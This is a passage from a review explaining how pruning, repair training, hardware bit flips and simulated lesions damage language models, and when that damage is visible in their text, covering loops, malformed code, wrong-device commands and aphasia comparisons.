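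Code fails in a way that software can catch. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased mismatched brackets. In one program from a pruned model, the expression `arr[n - 1 - i)` opens with a square bracket and closes with a round one. A person skimming the program could miss this, but the program won't run, whereas no similar check catches a wrong multiplication in prose.

These results show that a model can lose reasoning ability without producing degenerate text, but they come mostly from removing single layers. Removing more layers often does break the text. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues removed nine of the 36 layers in their Qwen model, 84% of its outputs ended in a loop, such as "step step step step". When they removed more than about 13 layers, the text became unrelated fragments that no longer repeated, so a monitor that only counted loops would have shown an improvement as the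 model got worse.

Models that reason at length can also start looping after small removals. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) describes a model with missing layers that found the correct solution to a maths problem, then kept going back over the same rejected alternatives, writing "But wait, let me check again". Each sentence is fluent, but the repetition is obvious to anyone who reads a page of the output.

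### A valid command for the wrong device

When a model's answer is a software command, researchers can identify exactly which part is wrong. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested four Qwen models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on more than 19,500 smart-home requests. They removed layers, groups of units, or both from the smaller models. They removed experts from the largest, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many parallel subnetworks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. They then fine-tuned every pruned model on about 50,000 examples to repair the damage.

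Suppose a home has a light in the guest bedroom and another in the master bedroom, and someone asks the system to set the guest bedroom light to 30. In one dataset's format, the correct command is `guest_bedroom.light.set_brightness(30)`. A damaged model might instead write `master_bedroom.light.set_brightness(30)`. The syntax is correct, the light exists, and 30 is a permitted brightness, so a program that checks only these things will carry out the command. Only the device is wrong, and you can't tell that from the command without comparing it with the request.

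The study scored these four parts separately. With half of the targeted structure removed, the smaller models' accuracy fell by 24.2 percentage points on the device, 21.1 on the operation, 20.7 on the value and 14.5 on the argument. The researchers conclude that pruning damages the specific details before the general intent.

The gap between device and operation is only about three points, and guessing may account for some of it. A home has few operations and many devices, so a model that guesses will get the operation right more often than the device. The researchers compared raw accuracies, whereas Wang and Bagci corrected for guessing. The larger gap between value and argument is better evidence, but guessing may explain some of it too. All four models also come from the same family.

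Heavy pruning also made the models refuse commands they should have carried out. They were supposed to output `error_input` when a request named a device or setting that didn't exist. The intact version of the older 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, refused 7.7% of the requests it could have fulfilled. At 50% pruning, this rose to 56.2% when the researchers removed layers by angular distance, and to 80.8% when they removed groups of units with a method called FLAP. The FLAP version also took no action on 99.9% of impossible requests, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test made up only of those. A mistaken refusal is in the correct format and can look like caution. Users will notice that a light hasn't changed, but they may well assume the light is faulty.

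The mixture-of-experts model seemed much less affected. Removing 70% of its experts changed its average accuracy by only 0.37 points. Yet as researchers raised the share of removed experts from zero to 90%, 14.1% of the requests in one dataset switched between right and wrong at least once. Among requests that were only partly possible, 33.7% switched. Some of this is ordinary instability, since 18.4% of the partly possible requests also switched when the researchers ran the intact model three times with random sampling. The 33.7% and 18.4% aren't directly comparable, because an answer has more chances to switch across ten pruning levels than across three runs. Still, the switching is a reason not to assume that a stable average means the same requests succeed at each pruning level.

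### Does repair make damage harder to see?

The smart-home study reports results for the pruned models only after repair, so it can't show what repair changed. Repair plausibly restores form more than content, because every training example is well-formed text, while a particular lost fact may not appear in any of them.

Results from Gromov and colleagues fit this idea. They repaired their models with further training on ordinary web text, which brought next-token prediction close to its original level. Prediction declined only slowly as they removed more layers, so repaired models could still predict ordinary text fairly well after their accuracy on MMLU's exam questions had collapsed to chance. Predicting text well isn't the same as writing fluently, but the two are closely related.

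Zhang, Yuan and colleagues observed looping while repairing their Qwen model, which was missing nine layers. They trained it to match the intact model's predictions on text that the damaged model had written. In one run, 55 to 75% of its outputs looped at first, but the looping, the most conspicuous symptom, subsided after around 80 of the 710 training steps. At the end of training, the model's average score on eight writing, maths and programming tasks was still below 50, compared with 75 for the intact model.

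After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the damaged model's multiple-choice average recovered to 74.9%, close to the intact model's 76.7%, but its average on the eight tasks reached only 21.2. An engineer who checked the repair only by the likelihood the model assigned to each answer option would have approved a model that could hardly do those tasks.

Even extensive repair can leave basic skills damaged. Shrestha and colleagues examined Minitron, a public model made by deleting half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Pruning had cut its accuracy on the one-digit arithmetic problems from 58% to 13%, and neither that training nor their own fine-tuning restored it. In one of their programming tests, a repaired Qwen model wrote valid code much more often than correct code. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) reports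 that the ability to follow instructions declines first under pruning and gains the most from repair.

Repair also restores content, which is evidence against the idea. Shrestha and colleagues took models missing about a quarter of their layers and trained them on the intact models' solutions to GSM8K's practice problems. Llama's score on the test problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% when intact. Qwen rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

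Repair could probably recover more than these figures show. Llama kept about 76% of its GSM8K score after repair training on general instructions, compared with 65% after training on the kind of problem in the test, which should have helped most. For Mistral, the shares were about 40% and 25%.

Two other studies found that form and content recovered together. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), fine-tuning raised accuracy on maths and code and reduced what the paper calls "traps", a sign of instability after pruning. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) reports that heavily pruned models produced malformed output and endless loops, and that repair recovered over half of the lost translation quality in one setting. Repair does not always restore form completely. Shrestha and colleagues still found unbalanced brackets and undefined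 variables in code written by repaired models.

Repair can restore a lot of content and still make the remaining damage harder to see. Suppose pruning turns 700 correct answers into errors, and 600 of these are loops, which a reader can spot. Repair then corrects 400 of the 700, and only 30 of the remaining 300 errors are loops. The repaired model makes far fewer new errors, but the share a reader can spot has fallen from 86% to 10%. It is an inference that real models follow this pattern, because none of these studies counted how many of the new errors a reader could spot before and after repair.

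## What do hardware faults do to a model's answers?

Engineers choose how much of a model to prune and can test the result before anyone uses it, but a hardware fault can damage a model that has already passed its tests, even halfway through an answer. Radiation, low voltage and worn circuits can flip bits in the model's numbers. Such faults are rare, so researchers usually imitate them by flipping bits in software, a method called fault injection. A flipped bit may change nothing, change one word or turn the answer into nonsense, depending largely on its position in the number.

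### One weight, sixteen bits

Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. One bit sets the sign, eight set an exponent and seven set a fraction:

$$\text{value} = (-1)^{s}\times 2^{E-127}\times\left(1+\frac{F}{128}\right)$$

Here s is the sign bit, E is the exponent bits read as a whole number, and F is the fraction bits read the same way. For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, E is 126 and F is 0. Flipping a single bit gives these values:

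| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by less than 1%, less than ordinary quantization often does. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit in effect prunes the weight. The highest exponent bit is 0 in any number smaller than 2, which includes nearly all weights in a language model. Flipping it to 1 adds 128 to the exponent E, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

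Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, traced how errors spread after a flip of the highest bit. Inside a model, each token has its own row of numbers. Flipping that bit in a weight put extreme values into one column of the layer's output, which affected every token. The next layer then spread the error to all columns. When they flipped the same bit in an intermediate result, the error stayed in one token's row. A normalization step, which rescales each row to a standard size, then masked it.

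The number format limits how far a value can jump. Float16 has only five exponent bits and can't go above 65,504, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. Sun and colleagues found float16 the most resistant of three common formats and bfloat16 the least. Quantization can erase some of a model's knowledge, but it also protects the model from the worst bit flips. Versions of one model that GPTQ had rounded to 4 or 8 bits kept nearly all of their accuracy. If the sixteen possible values of a 4-bit weight are 0.1 apart, a single flip can move the weight by at most 0.8.

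### From flawed reasoning to malformed tokens

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in models' weights and recorded how the answers failed as the error rate increased. The bit error rate, the share of stored bits that flip, ranged from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. Three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters attempted problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students. Other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters wrote programs for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The researchers ran every setting ten times.

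They sorted the corrupted answers into four types. Logical corruption is coherent text with faulty reasoning. Language drift is grammatical text that mixes languages, such as English and Chinese. Premature termination means the model stops before it finishes reasoning. Token corruption is a string of repeated or malformed tokens.

In maths, logical corruption dominated at the lowest error rates, language drift and premature termination appeared at intermediate rates, and token corruption dominated at high rates. The change was much more abrupt in code, where logical corruption dominated up to a rate of about 10⁻⁹, and above that rate every corrupted output consisted of malformed tokens.

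Logical corruption covers more than fluent errors. It includes wrong derivations, which a reader can find only by checking them, but also contradictions and loops, which are often easy to spot. Wen and colleagues don't give separate numbers for these, so their results don't show what share of the answers at low error rates looked sound.

Some of those answers may not have come from the faults. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits, so a rate of 10⁻¹² gives 0.11 flips on average, and only about one run in ten would contain any. Intact models of this size get many AIME problems wrong in coherent text. Unless the researchers excluded the problems that the intact model got wrong, ordinary mistakes would make up most of the "corrupted" answers at the lowest rates. The collapse at high rates is much better evidence of damage from faults, because intact models rarely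 answer a maths problem with malformed tokens.

Wen and colleagues attribute the abrupt change in code to its strict syntax. That explains why a slightly damaged program fails its tests, but not why the output turns into malformed tokens. They also used different models for maths and code, so the task may not be the cause. Another possible cause is flips in the highest exponent bit, which can make a weight enormous. At a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, about 11 bits flip in the 7-billion-parameter model. One bit in sixteen is the highest exponent bit, so on average less than one weight becomes enormous. At 10⁻⁹, about seven do. The abrupt change happens roughly where enormous weights become almost certain, but nobody has tested whether they cause it.

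The effect also depended on which part of the model contained the flips. In the maths task, flip rates between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸ in the main computing blocks of each layer led to malformed tokens. The table that converts input tokens into numbers tolerated much higher rates. One likely reason is that generating an answer uses only the rows for tokens in the prompt or the answer, so most flips in the table don't affect that answer.

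### Realistic error rates

Wen and colleagues collected typical error rates from earlier hardware studies. The last column below shows each rate multiplied by the 112 billion bits in the example model.

| Hardware | Bit error rate | Flipped bits in a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre memory with error correction | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 to 1 |
| On-chip memory at normal voltage | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ | 11 to 1,100 |
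| On-chip memory at reduced voltage | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 |
| Systems exposed to radiation | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 110,000 to 1.1 million |

On-chip memory holds only part of a model at a time, so the simulation's figures for it apply less well to a real chip. Sun and colleagues also assume that error correction covers the caches and registers of the graphics processors that run language models. Error correction adds extra bits to each stored number so the hardware can repair a single flip. In a data centre, then, a model of this size would usually have at most one flipped weight. The complete collapse that Wen and colleagues saw at high rates is more relevant to devices that save power by lowering the voltage, or to computers in space.

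### What a single fault does

Three larger studies tested one fault at a time, which is closer to data-centre conditions. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per trial in three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on 13 tasks. Accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points on maths and code.

These averages combine many harmless flips with a few very harmful ones. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.0% without faults and 62.8% when the flip hit the highest exponent bit. It scored at least 80% with flips at any other position. A 21-point loss at one of sixteen positions averages 1.3 points across all of them. The measured loss from random flips at the same stage was also 1.3 points, so this one bit may account for nearly all of that loss.

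The timing of a fault also matters. A multiple-choice answer depends on the model's first token, so faults during that step did the most harm and later ones did almost none. In one maths problem, the researchers injected 100 faults at every fourth step. At most steps the model still almost always solved the problem, but at two of them accuracy fell by up to 10%. The researchers suspect that these steps produced important tokens, such as the numbers in a calculation. Faults in the last three or four layers were also more harmful, because few layers remained to dampen the error.

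Huang and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't classify the text. But they noticed that one model, DeepSeek, sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault, which resembles the language drift that Wen and colleagues reported. An English-speaking user would notice the switch immediately, even if the Chinese answer was correct.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran six models of 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters and flipped bits while the graphics processor carried out individual instructions. Depending on the model, 70 to 85% of single faults had no effect on the result. More than 75% of runs with eight faults went wrong.

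Most of the recorded failures were crashes or hangs. A processor handles memory addresses, which specify where to read or write, as well as the model's own numbers. Flipping a bit in an address often makes it point to memory the program isn't allowed to use, and the program stops. Illegal memory access caused more than 90% of the crashes. Studies that flip bits only in weights and intermediate results miss this kind of failure, so they overstate how often a fault goes unnoticed.

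The silent errors again clustered at the highest exponent bit. In the 32-bit numbers these models used for many calculations, flipping that bit caused silent errors in 23 to 24% of trials with GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, while flipping low-order bits did so in fewer than 1%. The researchers traced 200 silent errors to their causes and found that 178 came from wrong numbers and 22 from wrong but still legal addresses. They counted any incorrect output from a run that finished normally as a silent error, whether it was a plausible sentence or gibberish.

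### Distorted and subtly wrong answers

Sun and colleagues did separate the two. They injected more than 13 million faults, one per answer, mainly into models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Performance fell by an average of 2.28% relative to the intact models. The largest fall, 13.09%, came when they corrupted weights of Qwen2.5-7B as it solved school-level maths problems. In tests on Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, model size made no clear difference.

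Wrong outputs on the maths problems fell into two categories: "distorted" ones, which had repeated or meaningless tokens, and "subtly wrong" ones, which read normally but contained an error. In one example, a fault turned a plus sign into a minus sign in the second step, and the model continued from there to a wrong answer. Corrupted weights distorted 13.28% of outputs, while faults in intermediate results distorted only 0.89 to 1.21%. In most settings, the majority of wrong outputs were subtly wrong.

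The count includes every answer that differs from the official one, even if the intact model would have made the same mistake, so it doesn't show how many fluent errors the hardware faults caused. Suppose an intact model gets 10 of 100 problems wrong in readable text, and a fault turns two more answers into gibberish. Ten of the 12 wrong answers would then count as subtly wrong, although both errors caused by the fault are obvious.

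Something like this may have happened with Qwen. The 13.28% figure is probably Qwen's, since Falcon3-7B, the other model examined, produced far fewer distorted outputs. Qwen's score fell by 13.09% under the same faults, so distorted outputs could explain the entire loss. Falcon's score still fell by 9.36%, so readable new errors may account for more of its loss. To settle this, the researchers would have to look only at problems the intact model had solved.

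The position of the flipped bit again helps explain whether the output looks distorted. Flips in the two highest bits caused most of the distorted outputs, and flips in the fraction bits caused none. A fraction-bit flip changes a number only slightly, which might change the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens but doesn't garble the text.

The models were more resistant to faults when they wrote out their reasoning. When Sun and colleagues injected faults into intermediate results during the reasoning, the final answers hardly changed, because the models could sometimes recover from a wrong token. Faults were more likely to cause a wrong answer when the models were told to give only the final number. An odd word in the middle of a solution therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the final answer is wrong.

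Real hardware would often detect the most harmful faults in this study. Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in each corrupted weight because error correction can repair only one. But the usual error-correcting code still detects a double flip, as the AI company Adept explains in an account of its own faulty hardware. The program then crashes. Silent faults on protected hardware more often come from the arithmetic circuits, which this kind of error correction doesn't check. In the study, arithmetic faults distorted only about 1% of outputs.

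### How simulated faults differ from real ones

Flipping one random bit in software is easy, but defective chips often behave differently. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in individual logic gates of a data-centre graphics processor. They ran 63 small test programs, not language models, and examined about 600 million corrupted values.

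Only 1.01% of these values were infinity or "not a number", the code a computer uses for an invalid result. Another 50.68% were zeros, and the remaining 48.31% were ordinary but wrong numbers. A program that checks only for invalid numbers would therefore miss about 99% of the corrupted values. (This percentage counts values. One invalid number can spread through later calculations, so the share of faults that eventually produce one may be higher.)

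Fewer than 40% of the values with flipped bits had just one flip, and flips were more common in the fraction than in the exponent. Experiments that flip every bit position equally often therefore probably produce too many enormous numbers, and perhaps too much gibberish. Zeros are more like the effect of pruning a unit, which can leave text readable. However, many of the zeros appeared because a defect stopped the processor from writing a result to memory that already contained zeros. In a running language model, that memory might hold old results instead.

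Real faults also tend to corrupt many values together. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) cites experiments in which radiation beams aimed at AI chips corrupted whole rectangular blocks of a layer's output rather than single numbers. A corrupted block could do more harm than one wrong number, even if none of its values is extreme, so the single-flip studies may understate the damage from such events. The two differences work in opposite directions, and no study here has measured which matters more for the text users see.

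### Training on faulty machines

Researchers can observe real defects over a long period during training, but most of these studies measure the training process, not the finished model's answers. Ma and colleagues studied 15 faulty machines. Even on the worst one, corruption changed the weight adjustments computed at each training step by at most 5.1%.

The researchers also used the machines to fine-tune a finished model, Mistral 7B, on several sets of multiple-choice questions. On a reading test called CosmosQA, the version from a healthy machine scored 90.8%, and most versions from faulty machines scored about the same. On a set of maths questions, many of the versions from faulty machines scored about as well as the healthy version but disagreed with it on 35 to 42% of the questions. Changing the order of the training examples on a healthy machine produced more disagreement, 57%.

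One model failed completely, scoring 0% on CosmosQA after its training error jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a faulty machine. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the zero suggests that the model had stopped choosing valid options, which would be a visible breakdown. On other machines the error jumped earlier, and the models recovered before training ended. The machine that produced the 0% model also produced normal models for two other tests.

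Adept similarly reports from its own experience that invalid numbers are hard to miss during training, but errors that only slightly change the measured training error are "completely silent". Model size may affect which kind occurs. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, found that invalid numbers appeared when researchers trained larger models, and that the harm depended strongly on how stable the training was.

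Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective graphics processors from the data centres of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Thirteen had crashed training or caused strange results that made engineers stop it. The other ten had failed offline tests that used real training work. Because all 23 had shown some sign of trouble, the sample can't be used to estimate how many defective processors show none.

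Many of these faults were intermittent. In ten training runs from the same starting point, the training error jumped in only some runs, and at different steps. Some processors made an error every time they repeated the work that had first exposed their defect, while the rarest error appeared about once in 100 million repetitions. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective processors. About 40% of the defects appeared only around a year after installation, so testing hardware only when it is new would miss them.

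The errors also depended on the data. One processor multiplied numbers incorrectly only when the inputs were in certain ranges, and its results were off by less than 0.001. If such a processor ran a chatbot, it might handle most prompts correctly and make small errors on others. Those errors would resemble flips in the fraction bits, which never distorted the text in Sun and colleagues' experiments. But this is an inference from training hardware and simulated faults, since none of these studies recorded a chatbot's answers to users while it ran on a defective processor.

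## When does damage show itself?

A lot of damage is easy to see, though a defect that shifts a few results by a fraction of a percent may leave a chatbot's text looking normal. Some of the best evidence comes from testing damaged models for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury, most often a stroke. In Broca's aphasia, speech comes in short, effortful phrases that lack many of the small grammatical words. In Wernicke's aphasia, it flows easily but carries little meaning. Clinicians have standard tests for such symptoms, and several research groups have adapted them for models with missing or scrambled parts.

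### How many loops does the damage cause?

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged these parts in five models with about 1 billion parameters each. They damaged one of a layer's seven tables of weights at a time, setting between a quarter and all of its weights to zero. They collected 112,426 replies to 20 prompts, which included describing a childhood memory and repeating a sentence. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked every reply for 21 symptoms.

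More than half of the replies had at least one symptom. Repetition appeared in 43.4% and off-topic text in 39.4%, and some replies had both. Grammatical symptoms such as missing function words and clipped phrases were rare, each appearing in about 1% of replies on average. Some failures were obvious. After losing a feed-forward table in its first layer, one model described a scene as "the. the. the. the." Another lesion, in a middle layer, made the model write repeatedly that the boy was pushing the girl.

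Intact models had much the same symptoms as damaged ones, so these figures are weak evidence that damage usually reveals itself. On the open-ended prompts, repetition, stock phrases and off-topic text appeared at an average rate of 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in intact ones. Greedy decoding probably explains part of the intact models' rate, because small models easily get stuck in a loop when they always pick the most probable token. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several intact models without chat training also looped when asked to tell the story of Cinderella, until the researchers added a penalty for repeated words.

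The average also combines harmless lesions with severe ones. Removing a quarter of one table may change nothing, while removing all of another can destroy the text, so damage may still cause loops in some cases even though the average differs by only one point. Because the difference is so small, 43.4% can't be read as the share of damaged replies in which the damage shows.

The automatic scoring is another weak point. When Roll and colleagues had a Qwen model recheck 500 replies, its scores matched Gemini's barely more often than chance. A Gemma model agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of its judgments, but most symptoms are absent from most replies, so two scorers can agree often without detecting the same symptoms.

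### Why random damage is often harder to see

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, looked for the parts of a model that matter most for a particular kind of speech. They trained copies of two models, OLMo and OLMoE, on transcripts of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked the components by how much each contributed to that training. They then disabled up to 2% of the components, starting with the highest-ranked. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, 2% is about 20 of 1,024 experts.

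The models were scored on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test on which a score above 93.8 out of 100 counts as normal. The intact models scored only about 94 to 95, so a small drop could put them below the threshold, and a score below it means little by itself. Damaging random components lowered the score, and damaging the same number of top-ranked components lowered it more.

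When the researchers asked OLMoE how it was, the version with random damage replied, "YES, I am doing well today." The version with damage to its Broca-related components wrote only "Yes". OLMo, with damage to its Wernicke-related components, replied, "You are not an AI model." That reply is grammatical, but anyone who had asked the question would notice that something was wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that scattered damage adds only mild noise. They didn't test this explanation, and one reply to a greeting is weak evidence that a model with such damage can still hold a conversation.

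Roll and colleagues compared targeted and random damage more directly in a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. When they zeroed all 3.8 million weights in the attention "key" tables of the first 13 layers, replies shrank to about a tenth of their normal length. Zeroing the same number of weights at random left the length and variety of words almost unchanged. A layer uses its key table to pick out the relevant earlier tokens, and if all the table's weights are zero, every earlier token counts equally. Random zeroing removes only about 0.4% of the model's weights and leaves most of each table in place.

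A reply of normal length can still be nonsense, and the automatic scorers gave conflicting results for these replies. One found symptoms in 83% of replies after random damage and 80% after damage to the key tables. A second scorer, which checked for only ten symptoms, found them in 17% of replies after random damage and 20% of the intact model's replies. The evidence that random damage leaves conversation intact is therefore mainly the length and variety of the text.

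*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* searched for lesions that produce a chosen type of aphasia-like speech in 11 models of up to 13 billion parameters. Each lesion switched off a set of attention heads, the parallel units within a layer's attention part. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary speech, aphasic speech and "model scrambles", such as stray brackets and mechanical repetition. The search added heads to the lesion until the classifier rated the chosen type more likely than not, then restored any heads it didn't need. It succeeded in 54 of 66 settings, and the other 12 ended in scrambles. Because the search deliberately targeted aphasia-like speech, these numbers don't measure how often ordinary damage produces it.

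With 101 of its 1,600 attention heads switched off, Llama-2-13B-chat told the Cinderella story as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." It still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story, but the search that chose which heads to switch off had rejected any set that made the model answer no. That answer therefore doesn't show that short answers generally survive damage. On 15 other short-answer questions, the damaged models typically got 4 right, compared with 8.5 when intact.

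The aphasia-like speech was also fragile. Switching a single head back on usually made the reply lose its resemblance to the chosen type of aphasia. In 80% of those cases the reply became scrambled text, and it rarely became ordinary speech. Disturbing these models thus seems to produce scrambled text much more often than text that resembles a patient's speech.

### A few critical neurons

Some very small lesions destroy a model's output. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes work by Qin and colleagues (2026), who removed a few critical neurons (individual units of the network) and reduced the output to repetitive noise. It cites Lu and colleagues (2026) for a similar collapse in models that handle both images and text.

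Random damage has to be far larger than targeted damage to have much effect. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, the most sensitive model lost 5% of its score on short questions after 0.46% of its weights were randomly set to zero. Even in their smallest model, that share is several million weights. A model can therefore tolerate the random loss of millions of weights and still depend on a few units.

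A single weight can also break the text if a flipped exponent bit makes it enormous, but that is different from removing the weight. The studies of critical neurons are better evidence that a missing part can be essential. But those neurons were chosen because they were critical, so the studies don't show how often an accidental fault would hit one.

### Machine symptoms and human symptoms

If damaged models' replies resembled the speech of people with aphasia, experience with patients might help someone spot them. Roll and colleagues used the same scorer to compare the models' replies with 5,000 texts from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

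| Symptom | Human texts | Replies from damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Speech empty of content | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic text | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The intact models' tendency to loop explains some of the difference in repetition, but not why the models so rarely had trouble finding words. A person with aphasia may pause, say "the thing" and start again, whereas a damaged model nearly always goes straight on to another word, so a listener loses one of the most familiar signs of a language problem.

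Human symptoms also tend to occur together. In a smaller sample labeled by speech-language experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classic syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of human aphasia depend heavily on how the brain learns and processes language, and aren't simply what happens when any language system breaks.

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, are more optimistic about the resemblance. They tested LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, on 158 pictures it named correctly when intact. They added random noise to the weights in one layer at a time, varying the strength of the noise and the share of units it affected. For 97.8% of 278 people with aphasia, they found a setting that closely reproduced the person's number of responses in at least six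 of seven categories, such as correct answers, related words and invented words.

The 97.8% figure is high largely because the search picked each person's best match from 200,000 runs. With only five randomly drawn settings, about 35% of the people had a match this good. Artificial profiles without the links between categories matched about 26%. The damaged model captures some of the structure of human errors, but much less than 97.8% suggests.

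The model also rarely gave a real word that sounds like the right one, such as "buttercup" for "butterfly". Even in the most susceptible layer, these errors made up only about 8% of its responses, compared with 38% among patients who mainly make this kind of error. The two studies are compatible because a search can find settings that imitate individual patients' errors on a narrow task, even though typical damage produces a different mix of symptoms.

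### From related words to invented ones

When LLaVA was damaged, its early errors were harder to detect from the answers alone than its later ones. At low doses of damage, the model named 96.5% of the pictures correctly. As the dose rose, it began to give related words, such as "corn" for a picture of peas, and later invented words, such as "sassd" for a tractor. Anyone who can see the picture will notice both errors, but a reader who sees only the answer will have no reason to doubt "corn".

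Yang and colleagues calculated the dose by multiplying the noise level by the share of units affected. Accuracy fell to half at a dose of 0.73, which corresponds to a noise level of 1.46 in half the units. Above that dose, the model was wrong about most pictures, but invented words did not outnumber correct answers until the dose reached 1.21.

This gradual decline depended on which layers were damaged. When the researchers damaged the last ten layers, correct answers gave way to related words and then to invented ones. Damage to the first ten layers led quickly, and at lower doses, to invented words or no usable answer. Average accuracy was 20.2% with damage in the first layer and 71.9% with damage in the last.

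A follow-up, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), measured how evenly the damaged model spread its probability over the possible tokens. On a scale where 1 means every token is equally likely, the average was 0.271 for correct answers, 0.385 for related words, 0.592 for unrelated real words and 0.831 for invented words. So when the model calls peas corn, it still gives some tokens much higher probability than others, almost as it does when it is right. When it invents a word, the probability is spread much more evenly, which may be why the tokens don't form a real word.

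### When form fails before content

Strict formats reverse the order seen in picture naming, because damage can break the format while the answer is still right. When Wang and Bagci's models had to write each answer twice, most of their errors at intermediate damage were of this kind. The same damaged models got 69% of the questions they had failed right when they had to write the answer only once. They failed when writing the answer once but succeeded when writing it twice in just 1 to 4% of cases.

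A user may not care whether an answer appears twice, but format matters when another program has to read the output. Wang and Bagci also tested function calling, in which a model writes a command for software to run. They damaged four models with random noise or Wanda pruning and asked for commands in JSON. In this preregistered test, 68.4% of the errors caused by damage were format failures, and 77.4% of those format failures had the right function and details.

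Out of 100 such errors, about 68 broke the format. A program that rejects malformed commands would catch all 68, so format checks make damage much more visible here, but about 53 of those commands were otherwise correct. About 47 of the 100 commands had the wrong content, and about 32 of those were in a valid format, so the program could run them.

The pruned smart-home models described earlier could write valid commands for the wrong device, which seems to contradict this. But Wang and Bagci tested their models without repair, while the smart-home models had received repair training. That training may have restored their ability to format commands more fully than their ability to choose the right device.

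It is also unclear why writing an answer twice is so difficult. JSON held up better under damage, even though it has more punctuation to get exactly right. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations based on the intact model's confidence in what it had to write, and none accounted for the difference. In an earlier test, even the undamaged Mistral-7B gave the right sum for only 25% of two-number additions when it had to write the answer twice. So a broken template is a sign of damage only if the intact model could follow it.

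### Dose, location and format

Larger models seem to need more damage before it shows. Roll and colleagues found no symptoms in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters after damaging a single layer. When they removed a quarter of the weights from one type of feed-forward table in several layers at once, 41% of the replies looped. Removing the same share from the key tables made only 2% loop. With other kinds of damage, heavier damage also turns readable errors into obvious ones, such as malformed tokens at high bit error rates and loops after many layers are removed.

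In the 1-billion-parameter models, damage to roughly the last 30% of the layers caused almost no symptoms. But Huang and colleagues found that bit flips in the last three or four layers reduced accuracy more than flips elsewhere, and in LLaVA late damage first produced related words. Damage near the output may therefore be especially likely to cause errors that look normal, although none of these experiments compared readable and garbled new errors layer by layer.

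Ordinary sampling settings can hide some symptoms of damage. In one test on Gemma, damage to a feed-forward table made the model repeat itself in loops under greedy decoding. The loops disappeared when Roll and colleagues added some randomness and a repetition penalty, although the weights were still missing. A company that uses such settings to make its chatbot's writing livelier could therefore hide this sign of damage.

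The required answer format can make the same damage much more or less obvious. Wang and Bagci found that, under random damage, writing a bare answer was typically 1.5 times as fragile as choosing one from a list. Writing the answer in JSON was typically 2.5 times as fragile as choosing, and writing it twice was 8 times as fragile. By their formula, damage that leaves a model with 90% of its ability to choose an answer leaves it with about 85% of its ability to write a bare answer, 77% of its ability to write it in JSON and 43% of its ability to write it twice.

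## Why can fluency survive when facts are lost?

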